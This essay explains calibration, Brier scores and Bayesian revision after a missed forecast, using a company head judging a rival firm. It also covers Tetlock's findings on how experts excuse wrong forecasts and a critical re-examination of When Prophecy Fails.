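# Revising forecasts after a miss and judging rivals' abilities without wishful thinking

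## What it means for a forecast, and for a change of forecast, to be calibrated

A probability forecast is someone's estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Anyone who makes such forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and must then decide how far to change their mind. This is harder when the forecast concerns a competitor, because the forecaster usually has a stake in the answer and may believe the competitor is weaker than it is. Statisticians have worked out what makes a forecast or a change of forecast sound, and psychologists have studied how wishful thinking distorts both.

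Suppose the head of a company gives a rival firm a 10% chance of matching her best product within a year, and eleven months later the rival matches it. She now needs to reassess how able the rival is and how fast it will move from here. She also needs to know whether the reasoning behind the 10% was bad (perhaps she thought the rival could not hire the engineers) or whether it was sound and the unlikely thing happened. Finally, she needs to know how far she can trust her other 10% forecasts. Neither "I was wrong" nor "I always said it was possible" settles all of these questions, because one event gives much more evidence about some of them than about others.

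### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the standard illustration: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% happen in the long run. Ranges can also be calibrated. If a forecaster states 75% ranges for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, three-quarters of those ranges should contain the temperature. If the company head has put 10% on fifty different events, about five should happen. If none did, her 10% would be too high.

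Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, proposed treating it as a characteristic of a person's entire body of opinion, and on that view nobody can say whether the one forecast about the rival was calibrated. A calibrated forecaster should expect an occasional miss (an outcome to which she had given a low probability). If she makes ten independent forecasts at 10% and each probability is exactly right, she still has a 65% chance of at least one miss and about a 7% chance of three or more. The essay *Update Yourself Incrementally*, on the site Read the Sequences, makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. One toss in twenty will look like evidence against the correct theory, and the theory can survive it. If the company head had called the rival's success impossible, a single counterexample would have refuted her.

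The 65% and the 7% assume that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about rivals often are not. If all ten rested on the belief that rivals cannot hire good engineers, the misses would come together, and three of them would be closer to one piece of evidence against that belief than to three. Dawid's results on calibration hold for any subset of forecasts, provided that the person checking picks each forecast before learning its outcome. Someone who picks afterwards can make any forecaster look bad by collecting the failures. People tend to do this after a painful miss, because the failure is the only forecast they remember.

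Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In Dawid's example, someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow. Forecasters therefore also use a score that rewards telling one occasion from another. Brier (1950) proposed the best-known one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. To calculate the Brier score, forecasters square the gap between each outcome's stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), add up the squares for each forecast, and average these sums over all forecasts. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong.

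The company head gave the rival a 10% chance of catching up and a 90% chance of failing. Since it caught up, she scores (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62, which is very poor. If it had failed, she would have scored 0.02. If the true chance was 10%, her average score over many such cases would be 0.18. Saying "it won't happen" would average 0.20 and saying 50% would average 0.50, so she does best by stating what she believes. Brier wanted this property because he worried that forecasters would otherwise game the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought. He also scored ten actual rain forecasts and got 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have been perfectly calibrated but would have had a worse score of 0.42.

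Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) uses an artificial case to separate the two qualities. Rainy and dry days alternate, and the forecasters respond differently. The scores below use Brier's scale, which counts both outcomes. Foster and Hart count only one, so their figures are half of these.

| Forecast of rain on rainy days | Forecast of rain on dry days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
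| 100% | 0% | Yes | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.5 |
| 75% | 25% | No | 0.125 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is miscalibrated, since it rained every day he said 75%, but he is still far more useful than the calibrated one who always says 50%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, which measures how far the stated numbers are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among occasions that received the same number. The refinement part reflects knowledge of the subject. Calibration errors are easier to fix. If the events a forecaster puts at 70% happen 40% of the time, she can say 40% instead without losing any of her ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart prove that she can make this correction as she goes, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event among her earlier forecasts at the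 same number, and that it works in the long run whatever the weather does. A company head with four or five old forecasts at 10% has too few for this to work, because the frequency among them is mostly noise.

### Calibrated revisions

A revision, or change in a stated probability, can be faulty even when each forecast is fine on its own. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a woman whose probability that the Republicans will win the next US presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. An observer who doesn't know the right probabilities can still ask whether these changes are reasonable, because the laws of probability constrain how beliefs move.

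The constraint comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case equivalent to this one. A coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start. Five tosses all come up heads. The probability of this is 1/32 for a fair coin and 1/6 for a coin of unknown bias, so the likelihood ratio is 16/3 in favor of a bias. The odds of a bias rise from 1:1 to 16:3, which raises its probability from 50% to 84%.

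Before the sixth toss, the analyst can already work out what she will think after it. Another head, which she now expects with probability 80%, would take her from 84% to 90%. A tail would take her down to 60%. The average of 90% and 60%, weighted by their chances of 80% and 20%, is 84%, which is where she stands already. This is no accident of the numbers. Today's probability must always equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

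P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the principle its name. The intuition is that anyone who expects, on average, to be more confident tomorrow already has reason to be more confident today. Metodiev and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule is the only way of revising beliefs that satisfies the principle, though they concede that their proof assumes Bayes' rule.

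The rule allows some predictable drift. Suppose the rival's 10% chance of catching up is spread evenly over the year. After six quiet months, the chance that it will still catch up in time is about 5%, so the company head could have predicted in January that she would probably lower her number by July. This is consistent with the rule because there was also a 5% chance that the rival would catch up in the first half, which would have raised her probability to 100%. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, her July forecast still averages 10%. Augenblick and Rabin make the general point that someone who revises by Bayes' rule can move from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time.

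The same arithmetic applies to her opinion of the rival. Suppose that before the year began she held some general belief, such as that the rival lacks the talent to compete, and would have counted a year without a breakthrough as evidence for it. At 9 to 1 against a breakthrough, her confidence in that belief must fall nine times as far if the rival succeeds as it would rise if the rival fails. If a quiet year would have added 3 points, a breakthrough must lower her confidence by 27. She can call the breakthrough uninformative only if she would also have learned nothing from a quiet year. The odds determine only the relative size of the two revisions. Their actual size depends on the likelihood ratio, which has to be worked out separately.

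Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor who in 1631 described how witch-hunters treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. An executive makes a similar mistake if she takes a competitor's silence to mean that it has nothing to show and its announcements to be bluff. Either the silence or the announcements can be evidence of weakness, but not both.

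A forecaster's probabilities can be calibrated even if she revises them badly. For example, an analyst might receive two independent reports, a month apart, on whether a rival's project will succeed. Each report is right 80% of the time, and success and failure start out equally likely. The analyst uses only the latest report, so she says 80% when it is favourable and 20% when it is not. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both months, and her mistake of ignoring the earlier report shows only in how they change. If her first forecast is 80%, the second report has a 68% chance of being favourable, so her second forecast will average about 61%. Anyone who knows her habits can predict that drop. If she had combined the reports, a favourable second report would have raised her forecast to 94% and an unfavourable one would have lowered it to 50%. Weighted by their chances, those two forecasts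 average 80%, the same as her first forecast.

A forecaster can also be consistent without being right about the weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of no rain on every even-numbered day is entirely consistent.

### Doubting one's own reliability

In theory, it is hard to say whether the company head should trust her other 10% forecasts less. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose that over many days 80% of temperatures come in above the value she had called the midpoint. She must consider this nearly impossible, yet she cannot correct for it without breaking those laws, because each forecast already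 took account of every earlier outcome. Dawid found this hard to accept, and concluded that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities like a statistical program, to be modified or discarded when it conflicts with the record. He admitted that doing so is strictly inconsistent and does not guarantee better forecasts.

Dawid had left open whether some set of starting beliefs could correct itself from its own record, and Oakes (1985) showed that none can. Philosophers have tried another solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the mathematics to cases where the evidence about one's reliability is itself uncertain. Kadane's objection, probably the most important in practice,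 is that the theorem applies only to someone who has settled in advance how she would respond to every possible piece of news. No human being has done that, so real forecasters can learn from their records without much conflict with the theorem.

A forecaster should be judged on her whole record. Suppose a company head gives a rival a 10% chance of succeeding, and it succeeds. That miss is three times as probable if the events she puts at 10% really happen 30% of the time as if they happen 10% of the time, so taken alone it counts against her. But if she made nine other independent forecasts at 10% and none of those events happened, the full record favours her, because one in ten is about three times as probable if her 10% is accurate as if it really means 30%. If she gave 10% because she thought the rival could not hire engineers, and it succeeded by hiring them, the miss is much stronger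 evidence against that argument than against her general reliability.

### Motivated optimism about rivals

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, distinguish it from general overoptimism, which can have many causes, and from the broader category of motivated reasoning. They judged the evidence for the bias to be limited at the time, and noted that wanting something can also make people more pessimistic about getting it. *Not by desire alone*, a later paper, reports that newer demonstrations of the bias have eased those doubts. Its definition also covers a less common form, in which people lower the probability of an event because they do not want it, as they might with a rival catching up.

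Motivated optimism about rivals is believing that a rival is weaker than the evidence indicates because that belief is welcome. The motive is part of the definition, since people can make the same error without wishing for anything. They may lack information, knowing their own unfinished projects in detail but the rival's only from what has reached the market. They may also focus on themselves. *What competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) found that founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm, and participants in an experiment all decided whether to enter a market mainly by judging their own competence, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. Or the rival may be keeping its best work secret, so even a careful and disinterested observer will rate it too low.

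A good overall record can hide any of these. Suppose the company head has made a hundred forecasts at 10% and ten of the events happened, so her record looks perfect. Twenty of the forecasts concerned rivals' successes, and six of those happened; of the other eighty, only four did. Her 10% forecasts were therefore too low for rivals, whose successes happened 30% of the time, and too high for everything else, which happened 5% of the time, and the two errors cancelled out. Sorting the forecasts by topic is a fair test in Dawid's sense because the topic is known before the outcome, and so is sorting by whether she wanted the event to happen. From the split by topic she could see that she underrates rivals, but not whether the cause is hope, ignorance, inattention or the rivals' secrecy.

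## Working out how far one miss should move an estimate

The company head can work out how far her rival's success should move her estimate in five steps. She lists her hypotheses about the rival, writes down how probable the success would be under each one, computes the likelihood ratio, revises her credence in each hypothesis (the probability she gives it), and uses the new credences to make her next forecast.

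### A worked example

Suppose she had two hypotheses in mind. A "slow rival" lacks the people and money to catch up soon, and has a 4% chance of matching her product within a year. A "fast rival" has both, and its chance is 34%. She gives "slow rival" a credence of 80% and "fast rival" 20%, so her forecast is:

0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 34% = 3.2% + 6.8% = 10%

The rival succeeds. A success was 34/4 = 8.5 times as probable if the rival is fast, so the odds of "fast rival" rise from 1:4 to 8.5:4, which is a credence of 68%. If her next product is about as hard to match, her forecast for that one is:

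0.32 × 4% + 0.68 × 34% = 24.4%

Statistics courses, such as one on MIT OpenCourseWare, call the 10% a prior predictive probability and the 24% a posterior predictive probability.

A fast rival fails 66% of the time and a slow one 96%, so if the rival had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 66/96, or about 0.69. Her credence in "fast rival" would have dropped from 20% to 14.7%, and her next forecast would have been 8.4%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average to her original forecast, and they do: 0.10 × 24.4% + 0.90 × 8.4% = 10%.

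*Read the Sequences* recommends shifting a belief a little after contrary evidence and waiting for more. That suits a failure here, which lowers her credence in "fast rival" by about five points, but not a success, which raises it by 48. After one success, it would take six failures in a row to bring that credence back below 20%.

Two people can make the same 10% forecast, see the same miss, and correctly revise by different amounts. Suppose a colleague also forecast 10%, but thought that a slow rival had an 8% chance and a fast one 18%. His likelihood ratio is only 2.25, so his credence in "fast rival" rises to 36% and his next forecast is 11.6%. His revision differs from hers because she expected a larger difference between slow and fast rivals than he did.

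She therefore needs to have written down the 4% and the 34% before the outcome. Afterwards it would be easy to decide that even a slow rival had a fair chance. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists record their predictions in advance. Coming up with the numbers is also the hardest part. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that people can't say what a hypothesis predicts until they can imagine in detail a world where it is true, even if they think it unlikely. That is easy for a biased coin, but for a fast rival she would have to think through whom it would have hired, what it would have released by now and what it would be keeping back.

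### The effect of the starting credences

The likelihood ratio of 8.5 leads to very different forecasts depending on where the forecaster began.

| Starting credence in "fast rival" | First forecast | Credence after a success | Next forecast after a success | Next forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 8% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 31% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
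| 20% | 10% | 68% | 24.4% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 19% | 89% | 30.8% | 16.2% |

Someone who began at 1% gives the success as much weight as everyone else does, even though he moves by only about two points and may look stubborn. A more extreme case comes from experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes' Rule* discusses an analysis in which the data favoured precognition by a factor of about 11. A reader who had given precognition one chance in a million should now give it about one in 90,000.

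A forecaster who starts at 1% still needs a reason for it, such as knowing that few firms of the rival's size ever catch up. If the 1% was only a hope, the estimate will stay low even after the rival has succeeded several times.

### Hypotheses missing from the list

The top row of the table describes a forecaster who never considered the "fast rival" hypothesis. He forecast 4% before the success, forecasts 4% after it, and would still forecast 4% after ten successes in a row. He has no hypothesis that makes a success more probable, so he can only attribute each one to bad luck.

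Bayes' rule redistributes credence among the hypotheses on a list but never adds a new one. If every listed hypothesis is false, credence concentrates on those that fit the data least badly, which may be close to the truth or far from it (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*). In an example from *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which makes "careless" more than three million times as probable as "careful" if she started with equal credences. But even a careless kitchen had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of five positives, so she suspects that her test strips are contaminated. If she had started with equal credences in all three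 explanations, her credence in contaminated strips would now be above 99.9%.

An obvious remedy is to reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but Gelman and Shalizi warn that this is no small technical fix. Suppose the company head reserves 5% and splits the rest between slow and fast in the old proportions. If the unknown hypothesis would have given the success a 50% chance, its credence rises from 5% to 21%, and "fast rival" ends at 54% instead of 68%. If it would have given the success only a 2% chance, its credence falls to 1% and "fast rival" ends at 67%. She can't know which chance to use because she doesn't know what the hypothesis is. In an exchange reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), Barnard pressed other statisticians on this difficulty. Dennis Lindley replied that a probability of this kind always means "among the hypotheses suggested so far",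 and that he would include a brilliant new one if someone suggested it tomorrow.

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn Lindley's answer into a rule. They leave the probability of the unknown hypothesis unspecified. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, they split it off from the unknown part and keep the ratios among the old ones the same. The company head can then say that "fast rival" is 2.1 times as probable as "slow rival", which holds in both of the cases above, but she can say 68% only if she adds "if it is one of these two".

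*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the rule loses the usual guarantee that a learner's forecasts will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of the guarantee. The danger is that people can keep inventing hypotheses that fit the past perfectly and predict nothing. Suppose the forecaster who said 4% thinks of the "fast rival" hypothesis only after the success. If he is confident that he would have given it 20% if asked in January, he can count the success in its favour and forecast 24%. If he suspects that he made the hypothesis up to fit the success, he can give it 20% now, without counting the success in its favour, and forecast 10%; either forecast is better than repeating 4%.

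A mathematical result also gives reason to distrust the exact figures when the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) prove in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that when none of the available hypotheses is right, other ways of revising can outperform Bayes' rule. The company head would probably gain more from spending an hour looking for a missing hypothesis than from spending it deciding between 34% and 30%.

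### The estimate, the model and trust in one's own forecasts

So far the miss has changed her estimate of this rival and its chances next time. It can also change her model, the set of assumptions behind that estimate, including the list of hypotheses and the 4% and 34%. And it can change how much she trusts her forecasts on any subject.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote down revisions of all these kinds before he knew the outcome. He had given an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. If it happened, Christiano expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would also put more trust in a model in which engineering effort, more than the smooth growth of machine learning, limits how fast AI takes off, and might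 raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would also take a win as evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. An AI did reach the gold standard in 2025, and he conceded. He didn't state the matching revisions for the case where no AI won, but given his 8%, the 25% would have had to fall to 23.7% and the 30% to 28.3%.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a model by simulating data from it and looking for systematic differences from the real data. They think Bayes' rule is the wrong tool for this. In their own work on American elections, Gelman and his colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey answers showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut, so they let the effect vary by state. They never computed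 the probability that either model was true. The company head can't find a pattern in a single miss, but she can check whether other evidence fits her assumption that the rival is slow. If its staff doubled last year and its last three releases came early, she already had reason to doubt the assumption before the miss.

Economists have proposed more mechanical rules. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) describes one that uses a probability threshold. A person applies Bayes' rule as usual after an event she gave a probability above the threshold, and reconsiders her starting beliefs after an event at or below it. With a threshold of 5%, the company head would apply Bayes' rule after her miss at 10%, while the forecaster who said 4% would reconsider his assumptions. Both responses seem right. But events that a correct model puts at 5% or less will still happen occasionally,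 so reconsidering a model should not automatically mean replacing it.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies someone who uses one model at a time and switches when another fits the data better by a set factor. If that factor were 5, a person using only "slow rival" would switch to "fast rival" after the success, since the ratio is 8.5, and his forecast would jump from 4% to 34%. If it were 10, he would stay at 4%. The company head avoids this jump by holding both hypotheses at once. Ba also shows that a false model can last forever if it leads people to act in ways that hide the evidence against it. Investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never find out they were wrong. An executive who is sure a rival is slow may likewise stop watching it.

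One miss gives the company head little evidence about how far to trust her own forecasts. If she starts with a 10% suspicion that events she calls 10% likely really have a 30% chance, a single miss raises that suspicion to 25%. Four misses in ten independent forecasts are much stronger evidence. The probability of four or more misses is about 1.3% if each event has a 10% chance, and 35% if each has a 30% chance. Exactly four misses are about 18 times as probable if the chance is 30%, and would raise her suspicion from 10% to 67%. She should then read her next "10%" as about 23%.

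This calculation fails if the ten questions are related. Suppose that in January she makes all ten forecasts about the same rival, each for a different product and each at 10% for the reasons given earlier. The chance of four or more misses is 0.04% if the rival is slow and 46% if it is fast. Since she gives a 20% chance that it is fast, the overall chance of four or more misses is about 9%, seven times the figure for independent questions, even though all her forecasts were sound. In that case the misses are strong evidence that the rival is fast and much weaker evidence that she is a poor forecaster.

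Treating related events as independent can also inflate the estimate itself. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives the example of someone whose theory of AI did not predict GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. That failure counts against the theory once, but each later paper that finds another way of steering such models should count for much less, because such papers were to be expected once the model existed. Similarly, if the rival follows its success with a second product built on the same work, the company head should ask how probable the second product was given the first. If that probability is 80% for a slow rival and 85% for a fast one, her credence that the rival is fast rises from 68% to 69%. Treating the second product as another independent success would raise it to 95%.

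The Olympiad bet raised a similar question about how much one result should affect trust in the forecasters. Christiano offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, a likelihood ratio of 16/8 = 2, and claimed an eighth of a bit if none did (92/84, or about 1.1). He had first suggested that Yudkowsky's opinions should get twice the weight of his own after a win. A reader objected that a factor of 1.05 made more sense, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them and only indirectly compared their models of AI.

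### Unclear outcomes, near misses and bad luck

The company head may not be sure that the rival succeeded. Suppose she relies on a trade magazine that reports every real success but also falsely reports a success in 5% of the cases where there was none. The probability of a report is then 8.8% if the rival is slow and 37.3% if it is fast. The likelihood ratio falls from 8.5 to 4.2, so her credence in "fast rival" rises only to 51%, and her next forecast is 19%. A 5% error rate matters this much because slow rivals succeed so rarely that more than half of the reports of their successes would be false.

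*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes people who suspect that any news may come from a process that reveals nothing. The less likely the news, the more they attribute it to that process, so they revise less than Bayes' rule would require if they trusted the news. Such caution makes sense for a rumour or a staged demonstration, but there is little reason for it once customers are using the rival's product.

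Sometimes everyone agrees on what happened and argues only about whether it counts. On a prediction market about the Olympiad bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the main confusion was over whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of that year. The distinction decides who wins the bet, but a few months make little difference to what the result implies about AI. A forecaster should revise her estimate based on what happened, however the bet is resolved. Bad wording can still count against her skill at forecasting. Christiano had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest, and readers pointed out that his definition might select a problem that a machine could solve mechanically. He accepted that such a miss would count against him as a forecaster, but thought it would be weak evidence about AI.

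Timing needs the same treatment. A reader of Christiano's post said that a gold medal in 2022 should move people further than one in 2025, although the bet treated them alike. In the company head's case, assume that each kind of rival has its own fixed chance of succeeding each month until it does. A success at the end of month 11 then raises her credence in "fast rival" from 20% to 64%, and one at the end of month 13 raises it to 63%. If she considered only whether the rival had met the deadline, she would get 68% for the month 11 success and 15% for the month 13 success. "It nearly didn't happen in time" is therefore a poor excuse for a miss, and a forecaster whose rival catches up a month after the deadline has almost as much to learn as one who was officially wrong.

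Some misses are bad luck and should change nothing. If the company head gives a 10% chance to a seven on a fair ten-sided die and rolls a seven, every hypothesis she takes seriously gave that result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of surprise, which measure how far an observation changes someone's beliefs and how likely it is that the world itself has changed. The seven is improbable but produces no surprise of the first kind, because it leaves her beliefs as they were. She cannot dismiss the rival's success as luck in the same way, because it changes her beliefs a lot even after she allows for luck by leaving 32% on "slow rival". The second kind of surprise would matter if, say, the rival had merged with a larger firm in June. Her 10% might then have been right in January, and her next forecast should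 start from what she knows about the merged firm.

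## What forecasters do after a miss

By the company head's own figures, her rival's success should cut her credence in "slow rival" from 80% to 32%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave professional experts a similar exercise, and on average they revised their credences by much less than their own figures required. He described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of forecasts he collected over about twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.

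### How much of the required change experts make

In one part of the study, before anyone knew the outcome, Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work, how probable each outcome was if that account was right, and how probable it was if the main competing account was right. Bayes' rule uses these figures to determine how much each outcome should change an expert's confidence. Tetlock called the figures reputational bets, because an expert who states them has in effect promised to become less confident if the outcome favors the competing account. After the outcome, he asked the experts again how confident they were in their own account.

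He also sorted them by thinking style into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand ideas. The labels come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. When a result surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%, according to Collins's summary, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. After a success, both groups readily became more confident.

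Here is what those shares would mean for the company head.

| Share of the required change | Credence in "slow rival" after the miss | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 24.4% |
| 59% (foxes) | 52% | 18.5% |
| 19% (hedgehogs) | 71% | 12.7% |

The hedgehog's next forecast is barely higher than the 10% that has just failed. The error also builds up over time if she gives her successes full weight. A quiet year then raises her credence in "slow rival" by the full 5.3 points, but a breakthrough lowers it by only 19% of the 48 points it should, so the two revisions no longer cancel out on average. By her own probabilities, she should expect to end an average year almost 4 points surer that the rival is slow. Even a fox who gives her successes full weight should expect to gain about 2 points.

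An expert may fall short of the required change because she is stubborn, or because the probabilities she stated beforehand were more extreme than what she really believed. The required change is calculated from those stated probabilities. Suppose the company head, had she thought harder, would have given slow and fast rivals the same chances as her colleague did, 8% and 18%. After the miss she moves 16 points, which is right for those numbers but only a third of what her stated ones require. Her mistake was to overstate how much she would learn from the outcome. Some of the gap between hedgehogs and foxes could come from this, since people who apply one big idea to everything are likely to state extreme probabilities, but it can't explain why some hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

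### The defences, and when they are legitimate

Experts who had been wrong usually had a reason for not changing their views. Tetlock's book catalogues seven of these defences, and CXO Advisory's summary of it mentions three: the timing was off, it was a close call, and it was bad luck. Each defence is sometimes true, so it is useful to know what conditions would make it valid.

| Defence | When it is legitimate |
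|---|---|
| "The conditions for my forecast were never met" | The forecaster wrote the conditions down beforehand and would have disowned a success too |
| "Something from outside intervened" | Her theory has no bearing on how likely the intervention was |
| "I was almost right" | Her theory made a near miss more probable than the competing theory did |
| "Only the timing was off" | She gives a new date and a probability, and accepts a second miss if it passes |
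| "Nobody can predict these things" | Her original forecast was already close to what an uninformed person would have said |
| "It was the right mistake to make" | She is defending a decision, and the opposite error would have cost more |
| "Unlikely things sometimes happen" | The events she calls 10% likely do happen about 10% of the time |

It is easy to abuse the defence that an outside intervention caused the miss. Suppose that halfway through the year a large investor gives the rival all the computing power it needs, and the company head says that nobody could have foreseen it. She would have a point if investors chose whom to help at random, but they prefer firms with good engineers. The help was therefore more likely if the rival was fast, so both the help and the success it led to are evidence that the rival was fast.

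Forecasters who defend a miss as "the right mistake" confuse how likely something is with how to prepare for it. A government might sensibly prepare for a stronger enemy than it expects, because being unprepared would be worse than wasting money. That justifies the spending, but not estimating an 80% chance of a strong enemy when the evidence supported 40%, or keeping that estimate after the enemy turns out to be weak.

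Each of these defences should apply to successes as well as misses. A forecaster who says after a miss that she was almost right should also check which of her successes were almost wrong. If the company head discounts the rival's breakthrough because it came two weeks before the deadline, she should also discount her correct forecast from last year if the rival missed that deadline by two weeks. Few people check their successes this way, so the defences tend to raise confidence even when each one is reasonable on its own.

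Tetlock started thinking about the problem in the 1980s, when he watched political advisers explain away their errors about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet system was permanent. Neither camp's theory allowed for Mikhail Gorbachev, but both rationalised what happened. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people would have drawn the same lesson whatever had happened. A conservative who had expected the Communist Party to hold on could point to the attempted coup of August 1991 and say that it nearly succeeded. But he would still have to explain why a coup was more likely if his theory was right than if the system was collapsing, and a desperate coup seems at least as likely in a collapsing state.

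Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how often experts use such defences after a wrong forecast and how well the defences work. An expert who uses one isn't necessarily biased. Someone with strong independent grounds for a theory should be slower to drop it and should look harder for something odd about the case that went against it. But she already took those grounds into account when she stated her starting confidence, so they can't also excuse her from making the change her own figures require.

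### Do people double down?

The best-known story about people who cling to a failed forecast is more extreme than Tetlock's averages. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

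*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that most of the followers kept their faith after the prophecy failed, and that the group, which had previously shunned recruits, began to seek them. The book introduced cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. On this account, believers who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could not bear to think it false, so they reassured themselves by persuading others.

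Bunk, a history site, reports that the University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. On his account, the group had recruited for months before the prophecy failed, and afterwards Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped.

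Kelly's evidence on the earlier recruiting is strong. From April 1954 Martin was writing down messages that told her to spread the news and gather followers. In August Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, sent a letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Observers' notes from 18 and 19 December also describe vigorous recruiting, but these are harder to interpret because the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, and the psychologists could count that as a first failure. Kelly thinks this flexibility is a fault. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery-plot salesman, which the book treated as part of a period of little recruiting. Yet it presented the hour and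 a half she spent on an air force sergeant on the 18th as an example of the group's zeal.

The papers also show how much the researchers interfered. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything, and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin produced the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Laughead's words that night reveal little about what he believed a month later, even though he sounds like a man who had given up too much to change his mind. He spoke a few hours after the event, to comfort someone who had begged him for reassurance.

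Studies of other groups also give the book little support. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that showed no lasting conviction and did not recruit after its predicted apocalypse failed to occur, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies finding that failed predictions hurt recruiting by Jehovah's Witnesses. According to two influential reviews, many religious groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that fall apart, and that both reviews include Martin's own group among the survivors.

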